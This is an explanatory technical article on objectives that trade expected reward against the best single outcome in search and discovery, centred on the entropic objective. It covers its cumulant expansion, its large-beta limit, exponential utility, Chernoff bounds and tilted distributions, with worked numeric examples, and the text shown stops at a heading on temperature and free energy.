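# Objectives that trade expected reward against the best outcome in search and exploration

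## Why the best average and the best single result call for different searches

In many searches, a program proposes candidate solutions, a test scores each one, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. The objective is the quantity the search tries to raise, usually the average score of the candidates. The average is a poor guide when the user will keep only one candidate. For that case, researchers in operations research, reinforcement learning and automated discovery have built objectives that give more weight to the best outcome. Many of these have one adjustable number that moves the objective from the average at one end of its range towards the maximum at the other. A central example is the entropic objective, which averages scores on an exponential scale so that high scores count for more than low ones.

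### Repeated use and single finds

A candidate's score is its *reward*. A *sampler* is the probability distribution from which the search draws candidates. A language model that writes programs is a sampler, since the same prompt yields different programs on different tries. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a sampler is called a *policy*. The *expected reward* is the average score of the candidates a sampler produces, and the *variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from that mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the reward.

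Expected reward suits repeated use. A model that answers customers' questions delivers every answer, bad ones included, so its value over a year is roughly the number of answers times their average quality. But an engineer who wants the fastest version of a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor) can generate ten thousand versions, time them all and install only the fastest. The other 9,999 only use up computing time. Similarly, in some mathematics problems, one well-chosen construction proves a tighter bound, however many failed constructions came before it.

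Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, give this second kind of problem a formal statement. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while the model works on a single problem. They call a candidate solution a state *s*, write R(s) for its reward and r_sota for the reward of the best solution known so far. A *discovery* is then the event that the search finds a state with

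R(s) > r_sota,

and the larger the margin, the more significant the discovery. They add that a policy may have a very low expected reward, so long as it sets a new record once. In ordinary reinforcement learning the trained policy is the product, because someone will deploy it again and again. In a discovery problem the product is the one state, and nobody needs the policy afterwards.

Their kernel example shows how little an important improvement can change the average reward. Suppose the record runtime is 2,000 microseconds. Reaching 1,900 might take a real breakthrough, but if the reward is the inverse of the runtime, the faster kernel's reward is only about 5 per cent higher than that of a kernel that equals the record.

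The same distinction also applies to people generating ideas. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) criticised earlier brainstorming studies for judging groups by the number of their ideas or the average quality, although most organisations want a few great ones. They therefore defined a group's performance as the quality of the best ideas it identified.

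### Two samplers compared

The simplest search for a single best result is *best of N*, which draws N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Two invented samplers show how it can reverse a ranking by averages. Both give normally distributed rewards, Sampler A with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, and Sampler B with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.20. On a single draw, B beats A only about one time in six.

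For a normal distribution, the expected best of N has a convenient form. Let m_N be the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A sampler with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has an expected best of

μ + m_N σ.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this rescaling rule. B's expected maximum exceeds A's once m_N is above 0.20/0.15, or about 1.33, the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations. The table in *Expected values of normal order statistics* lists m_N as 1.267 for six draws and 1.352 for seven, so B leads from N = 7. For 64 draws, the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an m_N of about 2.34.

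| Draws (N) | m_N | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 1.352 | 0.668 | 0.670 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.717 | 0.869 |

The two are nearly equal at seven draws. At 64 draws, B leads by about 0.15, and its poor average no longer matters to anyone who keeps only the top candidate.

If a discovery means beating the current record, the better sampler depends on how high that record is. A record of 0.80 is four standard deviations above A's mean but only two above B's. With 64 draws, B has about a 77 per cent chance of beating it and A about 0.2 per cent. A would need some 46,000 draws to match B's chance. The two samplers are equally likely to beat a record of about 0.667. Below that level, for example at 0.65, A's higher mean gives it the better chance for any given number of draws, even in a search that keeps only one result.

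The best choice of source also depends on the fee for each draw. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a problem in which a searcher pays a fee to learn the reward from each of several sources and finally takes the best. His rule gives each source a reservation price, which is the fallback reward at which the expected gain from trying it equals the fee. The searcher tries the source with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best reward found so far exceeds all the remaining reservation prices. If the fee is 0.01, the reservation price is about 0.625 for A and 0.651 for B, so the searcher should try B first despite its lower mean. If the fee is 0.02, the reservation prices are about 0.600 and 0.580, so the searcher should try A first. Raising the fee therefore favours a good average over a wide spread.

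Assuming normal distributions also understates how far the two aims can diverge. The expected best of N normal draws rises slowly with N, to at most the square root of 2 log N standard deviations above the mean. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, posted in 2026, though the work is older) studies sources with heavy tails, where very large values are rare but much less rare than under a normal curve. For these sources, the expected maximum of N draws grows roughly as N to the power 1/α, where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, quadrupling the number of draws roughly doubles the expected maximum.

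Carpentier and Valko study a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several sources to sample and observes only the result from that source. The standard goal is to maximise the sum of the results, so the learner should settle on the source with the highest mean. If the goal is instead to find the single largest value, it should settle on the source with the heaviest tail. They point out that this source often has a small mean, so a standard algorithm tends to abandon it.

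*Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) connects the same problem to search heuristics for hard combinatorial puzzles, where each restart is worthwhile only if it beats the best solution so far. It also shows that, under a broad definition of regret (the shortfall against an ideal strategy), no policy is guaranteed to do as well in the long run as an oracle that always plays the single best source. Every draw gives information about a source's mean, but only rare draws reveal its far tail, so a learner can easily abandon a source before seeing any of them.

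### What training on the average does to a sampler

The samplers discussed so far are fixed. Most current systems retrain the sampler as results come in, so the objective determines what kind of sampler results.

The common training rule is the *policy gradient*. The system draws a batch of candidates, scores them, and adjusts the sampler so that some candidates become more likely and others less. The weight that decides the direction and size of each adjustment is the candidate's *advantage*. In the standard rule the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward:

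gradient = average over candidates y of [advantage(y) × ∇ log π(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the sampler produces y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of adjustment that raises this probability fastest. Take sampler B with its mean of 0.40 as the baseline. A candidate that scores 0.80 has an advantage of +0.40, and one that scores 0 has an advantage of −0.40. Two candidates at 0.60 together weigh as much as the one at 0.80. That is correct bookkeeping for an average, but if the record is 0.75 only the candidate at 0.80 is worth anything.

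In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) named this mismatch the "expectation problem". They trained a neural network to propose short mathematical formulas that fit a dataset. A user wants the one formula that fits best, but the policy gradient improves the typical formula.

Maximizing the average reward and maximizing the best single result would share an optimum if rewards were fixed and training could move the sampler's probability anywhere and ran to perfection. The sampler with the highest expected reward would then always produce the best candidate. Real training falls short of this because it sees a limited number of draws, makes small adjustments, and begins from a sampler that already prefers certain kinds of answer. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, attribute most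 of the problem to that starting point. A pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few familiar solutions, and average-reward training tends to refine those and never reach better ones elsewhere.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) describe an average reward that keeps rising while the maximum stalls. They argue that in a discovery problem, raising the average without raising the maximum is not progress. They attribute the stall to the expected-reward objective penalising variance. Taken literally, this is too strong, since expected reward contains no variance term and two samplers with the same mean score the same whatever their spread. The spread shrinks as a side effect when training shifts probability onto candidates that already score above average. Their experiments also cannot show that expected reward alone causes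 the stall, because their baseline, TTT-Discover, already trains on the entropic objective.

The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the usual measure of how far training has moved the sampler from its starting point, whatever the objective. For distributions P and Q, it is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value. For the reward distributions above, it is about 1.4 nats when P is A and Q is B, but about 14 nats when they are swapped, because B often produces scores that A almost never does. Training methods commonly use the divergence to limit how far the sampler moves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for instance, lower a candidate's advantage when the trained sampler is much more likely to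 produce it than the original sampler was.

### What a parameter is for

Even when only the best result counts, the highest reward a sampler could possibly produce is a poor objective, because it doesn't reflect how likely the sampler is to produce it. A language model typically gives at least a tiny probability to every text within its length limit, so a good model and a bad one can have the same maximum. The expected best of N samples is more informative, but someone has to fix N, and a search that retrains its sampler after every batch has no obvious single N to fix.

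A parameter in the objective can set how much of the average the searcher will give up for more in the upper tail. In the formula μ + m_N σ, N serves as this parameter because it determines how much weight the standard deviation gets relative to the mean. Choosing A over B gains 0.20 in the mean and loses 0.15 in the standard deviation, so A is the better choice when m_N is below 1.33 and B is better when it is above.

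Decision theorists classify objectives by how they treat risk. A *risk-neutral* objective depends only on the mean. A *risk-averse* one trades a lower mean for protection against bad outcomes, as buying insurance does. A *risk-seeking* one trades a lower mean for a better chance of a very good outcome. Jiang and colleagues express all three with one number, β. When β is near zero, the objective is close to the expected reward. As β grows, the objective approaches the highest reward, and as β falls far below zero, it approaches the lowest. They wanted an objective that values every high-reward outcome, including rare ones, and that can move smoothly between the mean and the maximum.

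The mathematics is older than its use in search. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) studied sequences of decisions under chance. They maximised the "certain equivalent" reward, the sure amount that a decision-maker with a constant attitude to risk would accept in place of the gamble. Much of the later work was risk-averse, with uses in finance, energy storage and robotics. In 2019, Petersen and colleagues searched for formulas with a different, risk-seeking objective that averages only the top fraction of candidates. Jiang and colleagues used Howard and Matheson's exponential objective to train language models on mathematics problems in 2025, and in 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied it to discovery, where the sampler has to succeed only once.

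## The exponential objective and what it rewards

The entropic objective is an average taken on a stretched scale. The search replaces each reward R by exp(βR), averages the results over the sampler's candidates, and takes a logarithm to undo the stretching. The risk parameter β sets how strong the stretching is. This gives the *cumulant generating function* of the reward,

K(β) = log E[exp(βR)],

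where E stands for the average over candidates drawn from the sampler. Dividing by β returns the value to units of reward and gives the entropic objective,

J_β = K(β)/β = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

If a sampler produces three candidates with equal probability, scoring 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, their mean score is 0.5. J_β is 0.545 at β = 1, 0.791 at β = 10 and 0.889 at β = 100, where it almost equals the best score. A negative β moves J_β below the mean toward the worst score, and at β = −10 it is 0.297.

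Papers on discovery differ on whether to divide K(β) by β. Jiang and colleagues do. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the symbol J_β for the undivided K(β), and so does *CURIO* (2026), which adds a curiosity bonus to the same kind of training. Riaz and colleagues restate the TTT-Discover objective with a factor 1/β that the original formula lacks. With one fixed positive β, the choice doesn't affect which sampler is best, because K(β) is then a constant multiple of J_β. It matters if β varies between starting points and the search averages over them. A gain of 0.01 in J_β adds 0.05 to K(β) where β is 5, but 0.5 where β is 50, so the undivided form gives more weight to starting points with a large β. Below, K(β) means the undivided form and J_β the divided one.

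### Small β: mean, variance and skew

For β near zero, a power series shows what the objective measures. The exponential expands as

exp(βR) = 1 + βR + β²R²/2 + β³R³/6 + …

Averaging each term gives E[exp(βR)] as 1 plus a small quantity x. Substituting x into log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − … and collecting powers of β gives

K(β) = βμ + β²σ²/2 + β³κ₃/6 + …

Here μ is the mean reward, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ is the third cumulant, which equals the average cubed distance from the mean. It is positive when the long tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. The coefficients μ, σ², κ₃ and so on are the *cumulants* that give the function its name. Dividing by β gives

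J_β = μ + βσ²/2 + β²κ₃/6 + …

As β goes to 0, every term except the mean vanishes, so J_β tends to the expected reward. The survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) uses the first two terms to connect the objective with the mean-variance criterion that investors have used since the 1950s.

The variance term increases with spread in either direction, so when β is small the objective also rewards unusually bad candidates. Suppose one sampler scores 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and another scores −0.8 with probability 0.1 and 0.2 otherwise. Both have mean 0.1 and variance 0.09, and they first differ in the third cumulant, which is +0.072 for the first and −0.072 for the second. At β = 1 their objective values are close, at 0.159 and 0.135. At β = 10 the values are 0.770 and 0.189, because the second sampler can never score above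 0.2.

The series approximates the objective poorly when β is far from zero. For the three candidates scoring 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, adding one term at a time at β = 10 gives 0.500, 0.933, 1.133 and 0.664. The true value is 0.791, and two of the partial sums exceed the best score available. Adding more terms does not help, because the series converges only while β is smaller than the distance from zero to the nearest complex number z at which E[exp(zR)] = 0, where the logarithm has no finite value. That distance is about 5.4 for the three candidates, and π for a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. *The Cumulant Generating Function*, a short online explainer, therefore recommends using the original definition when β is large.

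### Large β: factoring out the best reward

Suppose that the sampler has finitely many possible rewards, that the highest is r_max, and that it occurs with probability p_max. Taking exp(βr_max) out of the average gives

E[exp(βR)] = exp(βr_max) × E[exp(−β(r_max − R))].

For positive β, no exponent in the remaining average is above zero, so that average is at most 1. The best outcome alone contributes p_max to it, so it is at least p_max. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

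r_max + (log p_max)/β ≤ J_β ≤ r_max.

Since log p_max doesn't depend on β, (log p_max)/β goes to zero as β grows, and J_β tends to r_max. The same argument with the lowest reward shows that J_β tends to the minimum as β goes to minus infinity. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses this step for a batch of N scores, each with weight 1/N, so the correction is (log N)/β. For the three candidates at β = 10, the lower bound is 0.9 − (log 3)/10, or 0.790, which is within 0.001 of the exact value.

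If rewards vary continuously, the exact maximum may have probability zero. In that case, we can replace p_max in the proof with the probability of scoring at least r, for any r slightly below the top of the range. J_β eventually rises above each such r, so it still tends to the top of the range.

Between the two limits, J_β never falls as β rises. Since K(0) = log 1 = 0, J_β is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (β, K(β)). The curve K bends upwards because its second derivative is the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution (the sampler's distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(βR)), so this slope cannot decrease. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) states the result for a particular class of statistical models, but the argument needs only a finite K(β). Raising β during a run can therefore raise J_β even if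 the sampler has not improved, so comparing values of J_β at different β does not measure progress.

Li and colleagues study losses, where lower is better, so a positive parameter in their version guards against the worst case. Unlike the maximum, the exponential average is smooth for every finite parameter, but they show that under their assumptions its greatest curvature grows in proportion to the parameter. Very large values are therefore impractical, because a gradient-based optimiser would have to take very small steps.

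### Two worked cases

For normally distributed rewards, every cumulant after the variance is zero, so the expansion is exact at any β:

J_β = μ + βσ²/2.

Sampler A, with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, has J_β = 0.60 + 0.00125β. Sampler B, with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.20, has J_β = 0.40 + 0.02β. The two are equal at β = 0.20/0.01875, or about 10.7, where J_β is about 0.613. A ranks higher at smaller β, and B at larger β.

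The expected best of N draws, μ + m_N σ, also ranks B higher once N is large enough. But it adds a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas J_β adds a multiple of the variance, so no single N matches a given β. At β = 10.7, J_β gives B a bonus of about 1.07 times B's standard deviation, roughly what the best of four draws gives. It gives A a bonus of 0.27 times A's standard deviation, less than the best of two draws gives.

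The other standard case is a pass-or-fail reward, 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The definition gives

J_β = (1/β) log(1 − p + p·exp(β)).

| β | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.159 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.247 | 0.717 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.551 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.770 | 0.931 |
| 20 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.965 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.993 |

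A rare success with probability p starts to dominate J_β when β is about log(1/p), because p·exp(β) is then about 1. That threshold is about 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred success and 13.8 for one in a million. J_β stays near the mean when β is well below it, and is close to 1 − log(1/p)/β when β is well above it.

J_β rises towards 1 down each column and always rises with p across each row. So on a single pass-or-fail problem, J_β ranks two samplers in the same order as the average reward does, whatever the value of β. But β can change the ranking when the search averages J_β over several problems, as Jiang and colleagues do. Suppose model X solves two problems with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, and model Y solves them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.9. Y has the higher average reward, 0.455 against 0.300. At β = 10, X has the higher average J_β, 0.850 against 0.765, because raising a 1 per cent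 chance to 10 per cent increases J_β more than raising a 50 per cent chance to 90 per cent.

### What a very large β optimises

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that their objective "tends to the max" as β grows. This is literally true of J_β but not of the undivided formula they print, which grows roughly as βr_max. A larger problem is that the limit of J_β is the highest reward the sampler could possibly produce, which can be the same for a good language model and a poor one, so if β were infinite there would be nothing left to improve.

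The undivided form shows what remains at a large finite β. Subtracting βr_max from K(β) leaves log E[exp(−β(r_max − R))]. Every outcome below the best drops out of this average as β grows, and so

K(β) − βr_max → log P(R = r_max).

When two samplers have the same highest reward, a large enough β ranks them by their probability of producing it. For a pass-or-fail reward, the search in the limit of large β maximises the logarithm of the success probability, as maximum likelihood training does. Dividing by β shrinks the differences between samplers but keeps their order. At β = 100, samplers with success probabilities p = 0.01 and p = 0.1 differ by only 0.023 in J_β but by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, in K(β).

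*The Cumulant Generating Function* describes the large-β objective as dominated by the single best outcome, and that is the outcome that matters. The problem usually fixes the size of the best reward, so training can change only its probability, which appears in the term log P(R = r_max).

Maximising this chance is not always wise. Suppose sampler C scores 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and sampler D always scores 0.9. C has the higher J_β once β exceeds about 69, but its expected best result does not exceed 0.9 until the search draws about 2,300 candidates. With a budget of 64 candidates, a searcher who wants a high expected best result should choose D, even though C has the higher J_β at β = 100.

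The limit also ignores results that are nearly as good as the best. As β grows, a sampler that scores 1 with probability 0.010 and otherwise 0 eventually ranks above one that scores 1 with probability 0.009 and otherwise 0.999. This reversal requires a β of about 6,900, so it matters little in practice here, but it shows that a search should not simply use the largest β the computer can handle.

With continuous rewards, the probability of the exact maximum can be zero, and then K(β) − βr_max falls without bound as β grows. The difference between two samplers' K(β) can still converge. Suppose one sampler's rewards are uniform on [0, 1] and the other's have density 2r on the same interval. As β grows, the second sampler's K(β) minus the first's approaches log 2. This limit depends on the reward densities just below the maximum, where the second sampler's is about twice the first's.

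### Shifts, units and heavy tails

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies E[exp(βR)] by exp(βc), which raises J_β by exactly c for every sampler and leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, a test that gives every candidate 50 points has no effect on the search.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number a turns J_β into a·J_{aβ}, where J_{aβ} is computed from the original rewards. Making the rewards ten times larger therefore gives the same ranking as making β ten times larger.

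The kernel problem, in which the reward is the inverse of the runtime, shows how easily this can happen. Suppose two kernels take 2,000 and 1,900 microseconds, and β = 10. If the reward is in runs per millisecond, the kernels score 0.500 and 0.526, and the faster kernel's exponential is 1.3 times the slower one's. In runs per microsecond, the ratio is 1.0003, and the objective is practically the mean. In runs per second, the ratio is about 10 to the power 114, and the objective is practically the maximum. A value of β therefore has no meaning without the reward scale, and two papers that both use β = 5 may have very different search objectives.

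A nonlinear transformation of the reward can change how the entropic objective ranks two samplers. For example, the ranking can differ when kernels are scored by the logarithm of speed instead of speed, because the logarithm shrinks differences among the fastest kernels. A best-of-N search keeps the same candidate under either score.

The exponential also limits the objective to rewards with light upper tails, because K(β) is finite only if the probability of very high rewards falls faster than exp(βR) grows. When the upper tail falls like exp(−λr), K(β) is finite for β below λ and infinite above it. For heavier tails, such as the power laws in Carpentier and Valko's extreme bandits, K(β) is infinite for every positive β, even when the mean and variance are finite. The objective then cannot rank two sources with such tails, although their expected best of N can be finite and quite different.

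An estimate of the exponential objective from a finite batch is always finite and never exceeds the batch's highest score. For a heavy-tailed source, the estimate keeps rising with each new extreme score as the batch grows, instead of converging.

Capping rewards makes K(β) finite, but the cap can then largely determine J_β. Suppose rewards are at least 1 and exceed r with probability 1/r², so their mean is 2. At β = 1, J_β is at least 90.8 if rewards are capped at 100, and at least 986 if they are capped at 1,000. Rewards between 0 and 1 always keep K(β) finite, and kernel speeds have a physical limit, so this problem is most likely where a score has no natural ceiling.

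### Exponential utility and a constant attitude to risk

The formula comes from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Economists describe a decision-maker's attitude to risk with a *utility function* u, which converts each reward into the value the decision-maker places on it. The certain equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed reward worth as much as the gamble, and it equals u⁻¹(E[u(R)]). If u(r) = exp(βr) with positive β, the certain equivalent is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], which is J_β. At β = 10.7, for example, one draw from sampler B is worth as much as a guaranteed reward of 0.613.

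Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate risk aversion with a choice between a sure 50 and a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. Both have an expected value of 50, and most people take the sure amount. The entropic formula values the gamble at about 5 when β = −0.01 and at 50 as β approaches 0. When β = 0.01, it values the gamble at about 700, so a searcher using the formula would choose the gamble over a sure 690.

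Howard and Matheson chose the exponential because they required that when every prize in a gamble rises by the same amount, the certain equivalent rises by that amount too. *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a reader's summary of their 1972 article, calls this assumption the *delta property*. Only linear and exponential utility functions have it, because it requires risk aversion to be the same at every level of wealth. Economists measure risk aversion with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′. If this equals a constant −β, then u″ = βu′, and the solutions are exponential, or linear when β is zero.

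Dividing by β after taking the logarithm makes the objective approach the mean reward as β goes to zero. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses expected exponential utility without these steps. It excludes a parameter of zero because the utility function is constant there and gives every gamble the same value, rather than its mean.

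According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* is considered the first work in its field and gave the field its name, and many researchers still use "risk-sensitive" to mean this exponential criterion.

The sign convention differs between finance and discovery. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write the certain equivalent of an income X as −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)], which is J_β with γ = −β, so a positive γ means risk aversion and a positive β means risk seeking. In finance, the *entropic risk measure* is the negative of this certain equivalent, so a larger value means more risk. Its name refers to relative entropy, another term for the KL divergence.

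A constant attitude to risk is convenient for search, but the goal of discovery doesn't imply it. If the record is 0.8, candidates that score 0.1 and 0.7 are equally useless as discoveries. At β = 10, the exponential still gives the 0.7 candidate about 400 times the weight of the 0.1 candidate. This can help training, because a near miss may indicate where better candidates are, but that is an assumption about how the search learns. A searcher who cared only about the probability of breaking the record would use a utility function with a step at 0.8.

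### A ceiling on the chance of a record

J_β also limits how often a sampler can produce a very high reward. For positive β, R is at least r exactly when exp(βR) is at least exp(βr). Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Applied to exp(βR), it gives

P(R ≥ r) ≤ exp(K(β) − βr) = exp(−β(r − J_β)).

This is a *Chernoff bound*. It holds for every positive β, so one can choose the β that makes it tightest. Equivalently, the chance that a single draw reaches J_β + log(1/δ)/β is at most δ.

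*Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, NeurIPS 2012) builds a planning method on this reading. It seeks a plan whose cost exceeds some level with probability at most δ. Its objective is the smallest value of J_β + log(1/δ)/β over all positive β, with cost in place of reward. At δ = 1 this equals the average cost, and as δ goes to 0 it approaches the worst possible cost. For normally distributed costs, it is exactly the mean plus √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations. The theorem requires E[exp(βR)] to be finite for every positive β, which again excludes heavy tails.

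Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on historical flight data. For one journey from Louisiana to Puerto Rico, a traveller could choose a route with an expected time of 12 hours 21 minutes but an 8 per cent chance of taking 22 hours. Another route was slower on average but had a 99 per cent chance of taking less than 16 hours 19 minutes.

For a searcher who wants high rewards, the same ceiling is only a limit on success. It extends to the best of N draws, because exp(β × the highest reward) is no greater than the sum of the N exponentials. This gives

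expected best of N ≤ J_β + (log N)/β

for every positive β. With normal rewards the tightest choice is β = √(2 log N)/σ, and the ceiling becomes μ + σ√(2 log N). For 64 draws, that β is about 58 for sampler A and 14 for sampler B. The ceilings are 0.744 and 0.977, compared with actual expected maxima of 0.717 and 0.869.

A low upper bound on the chance of beating the record can rule a sampler out. Against a record of 0.80, the tightest Chernoff bound gives A at most a 2.1 per cent chance of success in 64 draws, and the true chance is about 0.2 per cent. The corresponding bound for B is above 100 per cent, so it is uninformative. A high J_β does not guarantee a discovery either. Sampler C, which scores 1 once in a thousand draws and otherwise 0, has J_β = 0.931 at β = 100, but it has only a 6 per cent chance of beating a record of 0.9 in 64 draws.

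## How the parameter shifts a search

The effect of β on a search is easiest to see in the tilted distribution, which reweights the sampler in proportion to exp(βR). For a sampler π, it gives candidate y the probability

q_β(y) = π(y) exp(βR(y)) / E[exp(βR)],

The denominator equals exp(K(β)), so the new probability divided by the old one is

q_β(y)/π(y) = exp(βR(y) − K(β)).

For positive β, this ratio is above 1 exactly when R(y) is greater than the entropic objective, J_β = K(β)/β. Tilting therefore makes a candidate more likely if its reward is above J_β and less likely if its reward is below it. The odds between any two candidates change by a factor of exp(β × the difference in their rewards), regardless of what other candidates the sampler produces.

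### A batch of four

Suppose a search has drawn four candidates with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Before tilting, each has a quarter of the weight. At β = 2, the exponentials exp(βr), where r is the reward, are 1.49, 2.23, 2.72 and 6.05. They add up to 12.49, so the top candidate's share is 48.5 per cent.

| | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 0.2 candidate | 25% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
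| Share of the 0.4 candidate | 25% | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Share of the 0.5 candidate | 25% | 21.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the 0.9 candidate | 25% | 48.5% | 94.1% |
| Mean reward under the tilt | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.874 |
| Variance under the tilt | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.011 |
| KL divergence from equal weights (nats) | 0 | 0.142 | 1.114 |
| Effective number of candidates | 4 | 3.47 | 1.31 |

The effective number of candidates is 4·exp(−KL), which is 4 for equal weights and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. At β = 8, the search learns from little more than one candidate. At β = 2, the 0.5 candidate loses weight even though it scores the batch mean, because its score is below J_β, which is 0.569.

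### What the derivatives measure

Differentiating K(β) = log E[exp(βR)] gives

K′(β) = E[R exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)],

which is the mean reward under q_β. Differentiating again with the quotient rule gives

K″(β) = E[R² exp(βR)] / E[exp(βR)] − K′(β)²,

the mean squared reward under q_β minus the square of the mean, or in other words the variance under q_β. A variance can't be negative, so the tilted mean never falls as β rises. The variance itself can go either way. In the batch it grows slightly at first, as weight moves towards the outlying 0.9, and then shrinks once that candidate dominates.

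For the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio q_β/π, which is βR − K(β), and average it over q_β:

KL(q_β, π) = βK′(β) − K(β).

At β = 2, the divergence for the batch is 2 × 0.640 − 1.138 = 0.142 nats. Its derivative with respect to β is βK″(β), so it grows at a rate of β times the tilted variance.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states a more general rule. As β rises, the tilted average of any property of the candidates changes at a rate equal to that property's covariance with the reward under q_β. If the higher-scoring programs in a batch also tend to be longer, a larger β favours longer programs, even if length does not cause the higher scores.

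For small β, the mean rises by about βσ² and the divergence is about β²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance under π. Eliminating β gives a gain of roughly σ√(2·KL). *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) proves that for small divergences this is, to leading order, the largest gain any reweighting can achieve. For the batch at β = 2, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.130, close to the true 0.142. At β = 8 it gives 2.08, which exceeds the maximum possible divergence for four equally likely candidates, log 4, or 1.39 nats.

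For normally distributed rewards, both formulas are exact at every β. Tilting shifts the whole distribution up by βσ² without changing its width.

### The best reward for a given departure

The tilted distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. For every β,

K(β) = max over q of [β·E_q(R) − KL(q, π)],

where q ranges over all distributions on the candidates and E_q(R) is the mean reward under q. The proof takes one line. Since log q_β = log π + βR − K(β), the divergence of any q from the tilted distribution is

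KL(q, q_β) = KL(q, π) − β·E_q(R) + K(β).

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the bracket is at most K(β), with equality only at q = q_β. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) states the result in this form, where the bracket for any other q falls below K(β) by the divergence of q from the tilted distribution.

Mathematicians call the identity the Donsker–Varadhan formula, but it predates that name. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as essentially Gibbs's principle from the foundations of statistical physics, and traces rigorous treatments to Kullback and Sanov. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds that the maximum is reached only if the mean reward under the tilt is finite. Bounded rewards always meet this condition. But if the density of rewards falls like exp(−λr)/r², K(λ) is finite while the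 tilted mean at β = λ is infinite, so distributions can approach the maximum without reaching it.

Dividing by a positive β turns the identity into a statement in units of reward:

J_β = max over q of [E_q(R) − KL(q, π)/β].

A searcher may move from π to any distribution, but it loses 1/β in reward for each nat of divergence from π. J_β is the highest mean reward it can reach after subtracting this penalty. Samplers A and B have equal J_β at β = 10.7. The best move for B raises its mean reward from 0.40 to 0.827, with a divergence of 2.28 nats and a penalty of 0.213. The best move for A raises its mean only from 0.60 to 0.627, with a divergence of 0.14 nats and a penalty of 0.013.

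The identity also implies that no distribution whose divergence from π is at most that of q_β has a higher mean reward than q_β. In the batch, the tilt at β = 2 has a mean reward of 0.640 and a divergence of 0.142 nats. Giving the top candidate half the weight and the others a sixth each has a slightly larger divergence, 0.144 nats, but a mean reward of only 0.633, because the candidates with rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 get the same weight. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimum is unique. They also show that any distribution within the same divergence limit that nearly matches the optimal mean reward must be close to q_β, since a mean reward within ε of the optimum implies a divergence from q_β of at most βε.

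*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) uses a model of blind search to justify penalizing KL divergence. In the model, an agent draws random points until one lands in a target set, which takes 1/p draws on average if the target has probability p. The paper then defines a measure of search effort. The measure must vary continuously with p, add up when the agent narrows the target in stages, and be larger for less likely targets. Only a multiple of log(1/p) meets these requirements, and log(1/p) is also the KL divergence between the sampler restricted to the target and the original sampler. Each extra nat of divergence corresponds to about 2.7 times as many draws. This correspondence is exact for restriction to a set, but not for a tilt, which reweights points without excluding any.

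### Temperature and free energy

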